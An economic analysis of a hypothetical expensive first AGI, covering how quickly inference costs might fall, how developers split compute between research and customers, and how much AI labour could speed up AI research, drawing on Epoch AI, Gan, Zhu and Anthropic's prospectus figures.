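If an AGI existed and output hardly changed, there would be at least three possible reasons. The system might cost more than human workers. It might be cheaper, but firms might be slow to reorganise around it. Or firms might be using it heavily, but a shortage of human review or of customers might be limiting final output.

| Reason | Response to a large price cut | Where use is highest | Effect on final output |
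|---|---|---|---|
| High cost | Use rises within weeks | Highly paid or urgent work | Grows along with use |
| Slow adoption | Use barely changes at first | New firms and new projects | Grows after a delay |
| Human bottlenecks | Use may rise quickly | Work that is easy to check | Grows much less than use |

High cost can't explain the slow progress at the company that He and colleagues studied. The company set no limit on spending, and $856 a month is only about 5% of the cost of a full-time professional at $100 an hour. It still took ten months to reach its target. AI raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. This difference suggests that AI is hard to fit into existing systems, and the overloaded reviewers suggest a human bottleneck as well.

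Researchers can't settle the question for the wider economy with the Census figures, which include neither prices nor results. The most useful data would be records of individual tasks, with the cost of every attempt, the time spent checking, whether the buyer accepted the result, and what a person would have charged. Researchers could then calculate what share of the tasks for which AI was already cheaper firms still gave to people. A high share would be strong evidence of slow adoption.

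A developer could also run an experiment by offering a lower price for the same model to a random group of customers. The cut would need to make an accepted result cheaper than a professional's work. If the example system's price fell from $300 to $150 an hour, an accepted 1-hour result would still cost $177, and employers with access to $100 professionals would be right to ignore the offer. A cut from $100 to $50 would lower the cost of a result from $123 to $68. If those employers still didn't respond after several months, price would no longer be a good explanation for their not using the system.

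## Estimate how long the system stays expensive

On 1-hour tasks, the example system starts to undercut a $100-an-hour professional when its hourly cost drops from $300 to about $79, a 3.8-fold fall. If the cost falls by the same factor every year, the wait is

years = ln(required fall in cost) / ln(yearly factor of decline)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If costs fall threefold a year, this gives ln(3.8)/ln(3), or about 1.2 years. If they fall tenfold, it gives 0.6 years, and if they fall fiftyfold, 0.3. An error in the starting price matters less than one might expect. An AGI that cost $3,000 an hour instead of $300 would need only one more year at a tenfold yearly decline.

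The required fall depends on the work and on who does it now.

| Work the system would take over | Required fall | At 3x a year | At 10x a year | At 50x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-hour tasks, professional at $100 an hour | 3.8-fold | 1.2 years | 0.6 years | 0.3 years |
| Undivided 8-hour tasks, same professional | 8-fold | 1.9 years | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |
| 1-hour tasks, worker at $25 an hour | 29-fold | 3.1 years | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |
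| Undivided 40-hour tasks, professional at $100 an hour | No fall is enough | Never | Never | Never |

The third row assumes that the checker still earns $100 an hour. Cheaper compute doesn't lower that wage, which also explains the last row. Checking costs $12.50 for each human-hour of work attempted, and 92% of 1-hour attempts succeed, so an accepted hour costs about $14 even when compute is free. This minimum rises with task length, because more attempts fail and somebody has to check them all. It is $25 an hour on 8-hour tasks. Under the half-life model it reaches $100 on 24-hour tasks, and beyond that length a person is cheaper at any price of compute. With METR's softer curve, the limit is 56 hours.

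Using the system for long tasks therefore has to wait for better reliability or cheaper checking, unless someone can split the tasks up. Reliability would probably improve while the price was falling, which would shorten the wait for medium-length work too. If the system's time horizon doubled to 16 hours, it would complete 71% of 8-hour tasks, and its hourly cost would have to fall about fivefold instead of eightfold.

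### Why estimates of the decline differ

Published estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, mostly because the researchers measured different things.

The highest figures are for the price of tokens. Epoch AI tracked the price per million tokens of reaching fixed scores on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and the rates for other milestones ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest falls were the most recent, so Epoch AI was less sure they would last. In a footnote to a February 2026 article, it later cautioned that these figures don't account for reasoning models and are probably unusually vulnerable to distortion from models having trained for the tests.

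A reasoning model with cheap tokens can still give expensive answers if it uses many tokens per answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplied each model's token price by the tokens it used on a benchmark, and estimated how the cost of a given score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. It left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and 11.7-fold on a mock mathematics competition. SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, is the only one of the three tests that resembles paid work. The cost there fell an estimated 4.7-fold a year, but the 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so it may not have fallen at all.

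Looking only at token prices can also miss savings from using fewer tokens. OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used 5 million for a similar score that December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, but Epoch AI estimates that the total cost still fell roughly threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

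**New abilities and old ones.** In September 2026, Epoch AI reported a new estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The study, *The Plunging Price of Thought* by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games since 2023. At each date it takes the cheapest model that can reach the score and includes the cost of all the tokens used. Pplware's Portuguese news report on the study, *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, gives the average fall as 47% a quarter. But the cost falls 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches a score, and 32% a quarter two years later. These rates compound to about 75-fold and 5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern, with costs falling 31-fold a year for the highest range of science scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

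The faster rate is for new abilities, which would include a first AGI, but it may overstate how quickly the example system's price would fall. At that rate, 66% a quarter, the system would match the professional on 1-hour tasks in under four months. Part of the early fall may come from shrinking profits. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports the study's suggestion that whoever reaches a new level first can charge extra until competitors catch up, though Emberson and Roodman didn't test this. The example system's developer sells at cost, so it has no profit margin to lose.

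Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a better guide to the underlying cost, because competition keeps their prices close to what they cost to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices for these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on both the science and the mathematics tests. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attribute the remaining decline of about threefold a year to better algorithms.

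Some of that saving may still come from spending more on training. Tadepalli points out that developers can make inference cheaper by, for instance, training a small model for longer than would otherwise make sense. He cites an estimate that a tenfold saving in inference takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. The developer could get the example system down to $30 an hour this way, but only if it could afford another, much larger training run.

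**The cheapest model and the whole market.** *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the lowest estimate. It tracks the list prices of hundreds of models, combines scores from many benchmarks into one measure of ability, and estimates how the price per token changed at a given level of ability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold. At that rate, the example system would take 2.6 years to match the professional on cost. Other ways of handling errors in the ability scores give waits from about 1.5 to 3.9 years.

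Zhu's main index covers every model on sale, while Epoch AI's study assumes a buyer who always switches to the cheapest one. This difference explains only part of the gap between their estimates, because even the cheapest listing among Zhu's more capable models became only about 2.3 times cheaper a year. For 56 models with public records of use in 2025, a related index fell about sevenfold a year, and more than 20-fold when Zhu gave the most-used models more weight. The models people used may therefore have become cheaper much faster than the market as a whole.

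In Zhu's data, the price of a given model hardly changed. New models lowered the price of a given level of ability, and half of the total decline happened in two months, February and September 2025. The price did not fall from January to July 2026. The formula's smooth curve can therefore mislead about timing. The example system might stay at $300 an hour for most of a year, and then a single release could bring the price below the human price.

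Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, which would be the most useful figure for an employer. One version of the index rises 31% a year in logarithmic terms, another rises 79%, and a third falls 48%. Each covers a different period, and all the intervals include zero. The main problem is that Zhu had only one count of the tokens each model used per task, taken in the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. An earlier version of the paper reported that the price per task fell, but Zhu has withdrawn that finding.

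The table shows what some of these rates would mean for the example system on 1-hour tasks.

| What the rate measures | Yearly fall | Wait for a 3.8-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| List price per token across the market, for a given ability | 1.7-fold | 2.6 years |
| Better algorithms alone | 3-fold | 1.2 years |
| Cost of a given score, open-weight models | 4.6-fold | 10 months |
| Cost of a given score, cheapest model | 13-fold | 6 months |
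| Token price of GPT-4's science score | 40-fold | 4 months |

For a developer that sells at cost, 10 months is probably the best single guess. This assumes that the cost of professional work falls as fast as the cost of answering test questions, which nobody has shown. Higher chip rents would also lengthen the wait.

Costs fell much faster on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. According to *Imagine if the price of oil dropped 300-fold in a single year* (Ghauri, 2025), a short blog post that draws on the ARC Prize Foundation's leaderboard, a score of about 75% cost $200 a task with OpenAI's o3-preview and $0.67 with GPT-5.1 a year later. o3 had scored higher with more compute, at a cost Gundlach and colleagues put at about $3,000 a task. If costs fell 300-fold a year, the example system would cost the same as the professional in under three months.

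Expecting that in general would be a mistake, since the puzzles are narrow and developers had a year to work on them. But o3-preview is one of the few cases where a developer first reached an ability by spending enormous amounts on inference, which is how a costly AGI would come about. Such systems may have more waste to remove than ordinary models.

Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that rapid price falls also give buyers a reason to wait. At a 13-fold annual fall, an accepted 1-hour result from the example system would drop from $341 to about $187 in three months. Clients with expensive work that isn't urgent might put it off, which would leave the system with even fewer customers in its first months than one would expect from its price.

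### The best system can get more expensive

All these rates describe how quickly an existing ability becomes less expensive, but the cost of the best available performance has been rising. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the record-holding model on their benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, though each benchmark had only five to seven record-holders.

Both trends can hold at once. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, setting the record costs ten times as much as before. Higher spending accounted for about half of the progress on the science test. It mattered much less on the mathematics and software tests, where the records improved 12–14% faster than scores adjusted for cost.

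A year after the example system appeared, its developer might therefore offer a cheaper model that matched it and a stronger one that still cost $300 an hour or more. Anyone who compared only the stronger model's price with human wages would conclude that AGI was still too expensive.

### The dispute over lasting inference costs

Ord concluded from the rising hourly costs in his December 2025 essay that practical use of AI would fall increasingly behind METR's time horizons. Epoch AI's February 2026 article, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, replied to this and to Ord's related work on training. It accepted that inference can be expensive at first, but argued that the burden doesn't last. It roughly estimated that the cost of a given ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. If reproducing the web interface of a complex economic model cost $50,000 with the first AI able to do it,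 a 10-fold annual fall would bring this down to $5,000 after a year and $500 after two. Costs fall because smaller models are trained to imitate larger ones, new techniques reduce the computation behind each token, and developers train models to reason more briefly. Anthropic, for example, made Claude Sonnet 4 much less wordy than Sonnet 3.7.

Both positions can be true. Suppose the hourly cost of the best system at launch doubles every year, while the cost of any given ability falls tenfold a year. Each year's new ability then takes ln(2)/ln(10), or about 0.3 years, longer to become affordable than the previous year's. The wait for each new ability is short, as Epoch AI says, but longer than the last, as Ord says. If launch costs tripled each year and the cost of a given ability fell only fivefold, the wait would grow by about 0.7 years every year.

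The waiting time starts to grow only once new systems cost more than people, and they may still cost far less. Redwood Research calculated that models in 2025 worked at about 3% of the human cost. If that is right and their hourly cost then tripled every year, they would reach the human cost in a little over three years. Longer tasks can't explain the rising cost of the benchmark records that Gundlach and colleagues studied, though, because the questions stayed the same.

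Another reason Ord expects high running costs is that the alternative, more training, looks even more expensive. Developers use reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct results, to make models better at reasoning. On OpenAI's chart for o1, 100 times more inference raised the score in a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, getting from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times as much training, so a developer would find it hard to replace long thinking with better training.

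Epoch AI considers this evidence thin. The chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axis, and OpenAI had little reason to make this kind of training efficient while it was still a small part of the total cost. In another study, at a much smaller scale, a better training method more than doubled the gain from extra compute. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, an online discussion of his essays, Ord wrote that he expects the price of long thinking to limit how far developers can take it. He also expects some developers to go back to larger training runs. If they do, launch costs might stop rising.

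The case for a short expensive period is strong for any particular, well-defined ability but weaker for AGI, which has to handle nearly everything. Epoch AI concedes that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to be brittle and to perform better on benchmarks than on other tasks. A model below a certain size may be unable to work as a general agent.

Suppose a $30-an-hour imitation could do 80% of the example system's work and the original did the rest. The average cost would be $84 an hour, just above the $79 needed to compete on 1-hour tasks, and the original would account for about 70% of the spending. Buyers would also have to know which tasks the imitation couldn't do. The expensive period might end within months for routine work but last years for unusual work.

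### Time to prepare

The expensive period could give outsiders time to study and demonstrate AGI, as Ord suggested in his essay for Forethought. Demonstrations would be easy to pay for at the example system's prices, since ten attempts at 8-hour tasks would cost $25,000 with checking. Thorough testing would be harder to fund. Attempting 300 such tasks once each would cost $750,000, which a government institute could afford but most university groups couldn't.

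Testers who wait for the price to drop would miss most of the opportunity. At $30 an hour, the same 300 tasks would cost about $100,000, but by then the system would already be cheaper than a professional on 8-hour tasks. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on AI testing, describes the same problem with reasoning models. Outside testers would need to have funding and access in place before the system exists.

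A more serious objection is that the developer could use the system internally from the first day, including to produce training material for a cheaper successor. Suppose a million accepted 1-hour results were enough to train a model that did the same work for $30 an hour. Those results would cost $341 million, less than 2% of the developer's yearly compute budget. Customers already buying the system's work at the rate assumed earlier would save that much in about two weeks with the cheaper model.

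Ord's essay describes how repeating this could lead to rapid gains. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, started with a model that judged positions without looking ahead. A search program ran the model thousands of times to look many moves ahead, and the combination was a much stronger but slower player. DeepMind had two copies of this slow player play 25,000 games against each other, trained a new model to predict its moves directly, and repeated the process with the new model. Each new model was slightly worse than the slow player it imitated but better than the previous model, so the next slow player was stronger too.

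Go has clear winners, which made it easy to tell good play from bad. Work in mathematics and programming can be checked in a similar way, but much professional work can't, so the system would probably stay expensive for longer there. Ord wrote that the effects of inference scaling depend crucially on whether developers use it mainly to serve customers or to train new models.

If the developer uses the first version mainly for training, it may have little reason to sell it. Few people would pay $300 an hour for it, and releasing it would alert competitors. The public might first hear of AGI when the cheap successor went on sale, too late to use the expensive period to prepare. That period would help outsiders only if they got access when the developer began using the system internally.

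## Divide compute between AI research and customers

The example developer sells half of its $20 billion of compute and keeps the other half for research, but it could choose a very different split. To get the most from its chips, it should move compute from sales to research until the last dollar's worth earns the same in both. If B is the compute budget and x is the research share, the best split satisfies

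S′((1 − x)B) = R′(xB)

Here S′ is the value of one more dollar of compute used for customers, and R′ is the value of one more dollar used for research. If S′ is $1.20 and R′ is $2 of later profit, the developer should move compute to research. As it does so, it uses up its best research ideas and turns away increasingly valuable customers, so R′ and S′ get closer.

The developer can see what customers pay, but it has to guess what research will earn, perhaps years later. *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, describes how each researcher at Google Brain, formerly one of Google's two main AI laboratories, received credits to buy chip time in an internal market where prices moved with demand. Such a market can rank projects by how much researchers want the chips, but it doesn't show whether a project is worth more to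 the company than serving a paying customer.

### AI labour inside the laboratory

A costly AGI may pay for itself inside the developer's laboratory before many outside customers want it, because AI researchers are scarce and highly paid. At $1 million a year, a researcher costs $500 an hour, the same as the lawyer in the earlier comparison. The example system would therefore save money on short tasks, but not on 8-hour tasks that aren't split into shorter ones. If the developer can't find more researchers at any reasonable salary, it may be worth paying for the system to do the longer tasks too.

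The number of people who can check the work limits how much AI labour the developer can use. Spending the whole research half of the budget on AI labour would produce more work than the developer's 2,000 researchers could check full-time. If they each spent a quarter of their time checking, they could keep up with 4,000 worker-years of attempts. Those attempts would use $2.4 billion of compute, or 12% of the total budget, leaving the rest of the research share for experiments and training.

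### Rivals, investors and bills

Competition usually pushes compute towards research. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three laboratories that each choose what share of their compute to use for research. A laboratory that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but it bears only part of the extra risk of catastrophe that its speed creates. In the model, racing laboratories get through a critical period of AI development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff.

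Gan set the strength of the contest to make laboratories put half their compute into research, so the model doesn't explain that share. But it indicates how strong the contest must be to produce it. At a 50% share, one more month of delay would lower the model's measure of cumulative risk by 0.083, whereas a laboratory with no prize to win would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.0075.

Rivals can also make research less attractive by copying it. In the calibrated example in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a country six months behind the leader initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries, though nobody has measured this share directly. If competitors can copy that much, a developer keeps less of the benefit from its own research and has more reason to sell the models it already has.

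Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, gives some idea of how a developer sees the choice. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the company's core plan as using AI to improve AI, and says the company claims it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. By thezvi's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. A developer with that much cash can afford to use chips for research instead of customers for some time.

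But the company also has to pay for its compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts the total value of the compute deals in the prospectus at roughly $800 billion. Once the suppliers deliver the capacity, the five deals with the largest stated amounts would together cost about $103 billion a year on average, more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue. Anthropic must pay the minimum on several of these contracts whether or not it uses the chips. Unless investors keep covering such costs, the company will need much more revenue.

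### How developers have split their compute

Epoch AI estimated from press reports that in 2024 OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and training and $1.8 billion on inference for customers. Most of the research compute went to experiments, and the final training runs of released models took about a tenth of it. The figures rest partly on OpenAI's projections for the last quarter. They also leave out the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products, so customers probably received a larger share of all OpenAI-related compute than these figures suggest.

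By 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and customers (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Its total compute spending rose from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion that year (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). OpenAI could therefore spend about $3 billion more on research even as research's share of the total fell by about 25 percentage points.

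Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. The table combines Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI with Tom's Hardware's calculations from the prospectus.

| Developer and period | Compute spending | Research, training and internal use | Paying customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | About 74% | About 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | At least 51% | At most 44% |
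| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | At least 66% | At most 27% |

The remainder in Anthropic's rows is free access to Claude. The research column includes Anthropic's internal use of Claude as well as experiments and training. Dollar shares can differ from chip shares because the company uses several kinds of chip at different prices.

Anthropic kept at least two thirds of its compute for itself, even though its customers wanted more than it could supply. It may have expected the last dollar of research compute to earn more than those customers would have paid for the same compute. Or it may have been unable to adjust in time. The company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, demand grew very quickly, and not every chip suits every kind of work.

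At Google, researchers compete for chips with paying customers and with the company's search and cloud units. Andrew Dai, a former researcher there, told Bloomberg he left because he couldn't get enough compute to work on AI that understands images better. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, has said Google makes sure its main laboratory, Google DeepMind, has what it needs to build leading models. The Los Angeles Times report suggests the shortage mostly affects other work. Dai said a large training run in 2024 stopped some research projects for about three months. A developer can therefore maintain the total share of compute that goes to research while cutting the experiments that might lead to a different approach.

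Some well-known reallocations of compute had little to do with research. When OpenAI closed Sora, it wanted the compute for coding and business products, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026). OpenAI apparently expected those products to earn more than Sora.

### How GATE divides training and inference

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) treats the split as part of a decision about the whole economy. An imaginary planner decides how much to consume now and how much to invest in chips, other equipment, and research on hardware and software. The planner also divides effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) between training and inference. The planner's goal is to maximize total consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less.

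More training lets AI perform a larger share of work tasks, while more inference supplies more digital workers for the tasks AI can already perform. If AI can do 60% of tasks, adding digital workers to those tasks helps less and less, because output also needs the other 40%, which only people can do. The planner would then put more compute into training. If AI can do nearly everything but only a few copies can run, another unit of inference is worth more. At the best split, the last unit of compute adds the same amount to discounted consumption whether it goes to training or inference.

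A slow and costly first AGI can already attempt nearly all cognitive tasks but has too few copies. By GATE's logic, inference would therefore be a better use of compute than training that only widens the range of tasks. Research that reduces the compute each copy needs could still be very valuable, because the same chips could then run more copies.

A company would probably choose differently from GATE's planner. Some of the benefits of its research go to customers and competitors, so it may spend too little on research. Or it may spend too much trying to beat a rival to a discovery that someone would soon have made anyway. Epoch AI used a planner to avoid making assumptions about competition between companies. GATE has an option for a planner who undervalues research that benefits others, and another for uncertainty about what more compute will achieve, which can reduce investment.

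### How the research share affects the pace of progress

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses a simple equation for the effect of the split on AI progress:

pace of progress = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

F is the current level of AI capability, and φ(F) is how productive research is at that level. K is the developer's total compute, x is the share of it used for research, and ε is the elasticity of research speed with respect to research compute. In the baseline, ε is one half, so quadrupling research compute doubles research speed.

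The baseline puts 50% of compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Total compute doubles every six months. Under these assumptions, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The example system would fall somewhere between those points, so the results below compare research shares and don't predict what happens after it appears.

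With a constant share, the length of the period in months, T, follows from three facts. Compute quadruples in a year, so its square root doubles, and research at a fixed share becomes twice as fast every 12 months. Changing the share multiplies research speed by √(x/0.5). The total amount of research needed to finish stays the same. This gives

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

Gan calculates 22.1 months for a 25% share. The table adds other shares and shows what would happen if compute didn't grow.

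| Research share | Months if compute doubles every 6 months | Months if compute stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33.1 | 56.9 |
| 10% | 28.2 | 40.2 |
| 25% | 22.1 | 25.5 |
| 50% | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 80% | 15.5 | 14.2 |
| 100% | 14.4 | 12.7 |

Halving the share from 50% to 25% lengthens the period by only 4.1 months, for two reasons. First, with an elasticity of one half, research at any given date and level of capability runs at 71% of its former speed instead of 50%. That alone would lengthen the period to 25.5 months. Second, growth in compute makes up for much of the delay. A developer with a 50% share finishes when total compute is 8 times its starting level, so its research then uses 4 times the starting total. A developer with a 25% share finishes when total compute is about 12.9 times its starting level, so its research then uses about 3.2 times the starting total, only a fifth less.

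In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) gives the example of a developer that starts a year late and therefore has four times as much compute. It can follow the original path, one year behind, with an eighth of its compute in research instead of half.

The same calculation helps in judging proposals to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published *AI 2027*, has suggested minimum shares of compute for customers and for published safety research, such as 70% and 25%. That leaves 5% for capability research, so the period would take about 33 months. Extending it to the 69 months under Gan's common rule would require a capability research share of about 0.06%, which is close to a ban on that research for nearly six years.

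These durations depend on the assumed elasticity. If the period still took 18 months at a 50% share, halving the share would lengthen it to 23.4 months with an ε of 1, or 20.9 months with an ε of 0.3. Gan describes the inputs as a scenario, not estimates, and took several of them from an AI Futures Project example. Four papers use the model, but they don't independently confirm one another because the same economist wrote them all, using Anthropic's Claude to help derive the algebra and write the code.

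The model also treats all research compute as one quantity, although experiments and AI labour may contribute differently to progress. In the baseline, the same compute produces ten times as much progress at the end of the period as at the start, because AI has become better at research. A costly AGI might not be able to speed up its own improvement that much.

### What finishing a month earlier is worth

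Gan's equation can also show when a developer would choose to put half of its compute into research. Suppose its monthly compute budget, b, stays constant and it sells compute at cost. Let v be the extra value to the developer of finishing one month earlier. Moving another percentage point of compute into research gives up 0.01 × b × T in sales and shortens the period by 0.01 × ε × T/x months. The developer should stop when the sales it gives up equal the value of the time it saves. T cancels, which leaves

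x = ε × v / b

With ε = 0.5, the developer should put half of its compute into research if finishing a month earlier is worth as much as a month of compute, which costs the example developer about $1.67 billion.

Suppose the research would cut the example system's hourly cost from $300 to $3. By the earlier estimates, $10 billion of compute a year would then produce a net benefit of about $128 billion instead of $1.8 billion. Finishing the research a month sooner would therefore be worth about $10.5 billion to the developer and its customers together. If the developer expected to keep 16% of that gain, it would put 50% of its compute into research. If it expected to keep 5%, it would put in 16%, and if it expected to keep a third, it would put in all of its compute under the formula.

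An even split is therefore plausible, but small changes in expected profit could lead to a very different one. The formula somewhat exaggerates this sensitivity because it assumes that every lost sale is worth the same, whereas a real developer would give up its least valuable customers first. Growth in compute would also weaken the case for research, since the developer would lose less time by waiting.

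The value of finishing the research also depends on what happens to the research chips afterwards. In Gan's main case, customers can use all of them, so their share of compute jumps from 45% to 95% and a delay loses a lot of value. In another case, customers can't use any more compute than before, so a delay only postpones the improvement in quality. An AGI that costs $300 an hour would be closer to the second case, because few people would want the extra copies. Research aimed at lowering the price would then be worth more than research aimed at a stronger system at the same price.

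### Revenue that pays for more chips

Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate however the developer uses it. In practice, sales help to pay for chips, so a developer that puts too much compute into research may have fewer chips for research later. In the table above, raising the research share from 50% to 80% shortened the period from 18 months to 15.5. But if the lost revenue also meant that compute doubled every 10 months instead of every 6, the period would still last 18 months.

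*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models a similar loop in a competition between two economies. Income from successful use of AI pays for more hardware, which allows more use. In some simulations, this was enough to turn a small lead into lasting dominance, even without AI that speeds up its own development. In others, the follower caught up by copying the technology, or the leader couldn't add capital fast enough. The model assumes that AGI is reliable and can perfectly replace human labour, which makes the loop stronger than it would be for the example system.

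The strength of the loop depends mainly on how much revenue each dollar of customer compute brings in. Suppose a developer starts with $20 billion of compute. Each year after that, it buys compute with $10 billion from investors plus the previous year's revenue. Chip prices stay the same, and research speed equals the square root of research spending in billions of dollars.

| | Revenue of $1 per dollar of customer compute | Revenue of $3 per dollar of customer compute |
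|---|---|---|
| Third-year budget, 50% research share | $20 billion | $70 billion |
| Third-year budget, 80% research share | $12.8 billion | $23.2 billion |
| Total research over three years, 50% share | 9.5 | 13.6 |
| Total research over three years, 80% share | 10.5 | 12.5 |

If serving customers brings in $3 of revenue per dollar of compute, the developer that uses 80% of its compute for research is ahead after two years but behind after three. At $1, it stays ahead, because additional sales would bring in too little to make up for the lost research.

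The example system is close to the $1 case. Its developer sells at cost, and even if it charged customers the full value of the work minus the cost of checking it, it would collect only about $11.8 billion on $10 billion of compute. A high running cost therefore weakens the loop by leaving little profit on each sale and limiting sales to the few customers with unusually valuable work.

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic earned $1.16 billion from paying customers and spent $1.02 billion serving them, or about $1.14 of revenue per dollar spent on serving. That is close to the most the example system could earn. In the first half of 2026, it earned $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion, or nearly $7 per dollar. Tom's Hardware estimates that 66% of this revenue remained after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second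 quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

This fits the idea that AI that is cheap to run can pay for a rapid expansion, but Anthropic's compute spending nearly quadrupled between those two half-years, and its revenue in early 2025 couldn't have paid for that. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives an operating loss of $8.06 billion for 2025, on revenue of $4.59 billion, and investors covered the loss. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, relays figures for OpenAI of $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs for 2025. If those are right, OpenAI also depended on investors. The developer of a costly AGI could probably expand in the same way as long as investors believed the price would soon fall.

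The loop also takes time. If a developer buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, most of the chips paid for by this year's sales would arrive near the end of Gan's 18-month period or later. The developer could rent chips at short notice, but they usually cost more. Putting more compute into research for a year could therefore speed up progress at first and cause trouble only later.

Revenue also can't keep buying more compute at the same rate indefinitely. Epoch AI says spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year. It argues that for the leading developers to keep growing as they have, the world will eventually have to produce compute much faster, which would require dramatic economic changes. Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) gives revenue of $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion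 for the first three quarters of 2026. If demand for its models levelled off, Anthropic would have more chips to spare for research but less money to pay for them.

A developer with a costly AGI would probably still have older, cheaper models to sell. If these earned several dollars per dollar of compute, as Anthropic's did in early 2026, and the AGI earned at most $1.18, the developer should serve customers with the cheaper models until it had met demand for them. It might sell the AGI only to the few customers who would pay the most for it. If only a tenth of the $10 billion of customer compute ran the example system, the value of its work would fall from about $12 billion a year to roughly $1.2 billion, or somewhat more if those customers had the most valuable jobs.

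## Estimate how far the system speeds up its own improvement

Suppose the example developer spends $2 billion of its $10 billion research budget on running the example system as an AI researcher. At $600,000 per worker-year, this pays for about 3,330 worker-years of attempts. If the work consists of 1-hour tasks, 92% of attempts succeed, so the system does the work of about 3,060 researchers. Adding these to the developer's 2,000 human researchers multiplies its research capacity by 2.5.

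Progress speeds up by less than the 2.53-fold increase in research capacity, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If the elasticity of progress with respect to research capacity is one half, progress becomes about 1.6 times as fast (√2.53), and the developer makes a year's progress in seven and a half months. One half is an assumption. An elasticity of 0.3 would give a 1.3-fold speed-up, and an elasticity of 1 would give a 2.5-fold speed-up.

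The same work would barely change national output. At the $400 an hour assumed earlier, customers would value it at about $2.4 billion, or 0.008% of US output. An extra 3,060 workers would more than double a staff of 2,000 but add only 0.002% to a workforce of 160 million. A costly AGI could therefore speed up AI research noticeably even while most businesses had no reason to use it.

The 1.6-fold figure does not account for checking, which would occupy about 420 researchers full time. Subtracting them lowers the speed-up to 1.5. Longer tasks lower it further, to about 1.3 for 8-hour tasks, and checking 40-hour tasks would again take more work than the tasks yielded. These estimates also use a laboratory without AI as the baseline. A real developer would already have cheaper models doing some of the work, so the AGI would add less.

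### Where more capability stops helping

Tadepalli treats AI research as a large set of tasks, all of them necessary. People can do any task, and AI can do a share of them, α. The developer assigns people and compute to tasks so as to get the most research done. When α is small, all the compute goes to a few tasks and people do the rest. As α grows, the developer spreads the same compute over more tasks, until each of them gets only as much work as the tasks people do. This happens when

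α = X / (L + X)

where L is the number of human researchers and X the number of researcher-equivalents that the compute supplies. Beyond this point, people move back into tasks that AI could also do, and research capacity is L + X however large α becomes.

For the example system, the threshold is 3,060/5,060, or about 60%. The system can do nearly all research tasks, so it is well above the threshold. Teaching it the remaining tasks would not increase research capacity until its running cost fell.

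Below the threshold, research capacity is

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one kind of research work makes up for less of another. Tadepalli uses 0.61, the value in Epoch AI's GATE model. The table applies the formula to the example developer and gives research capacity as a multiple of what the 2,000 people could do alone.

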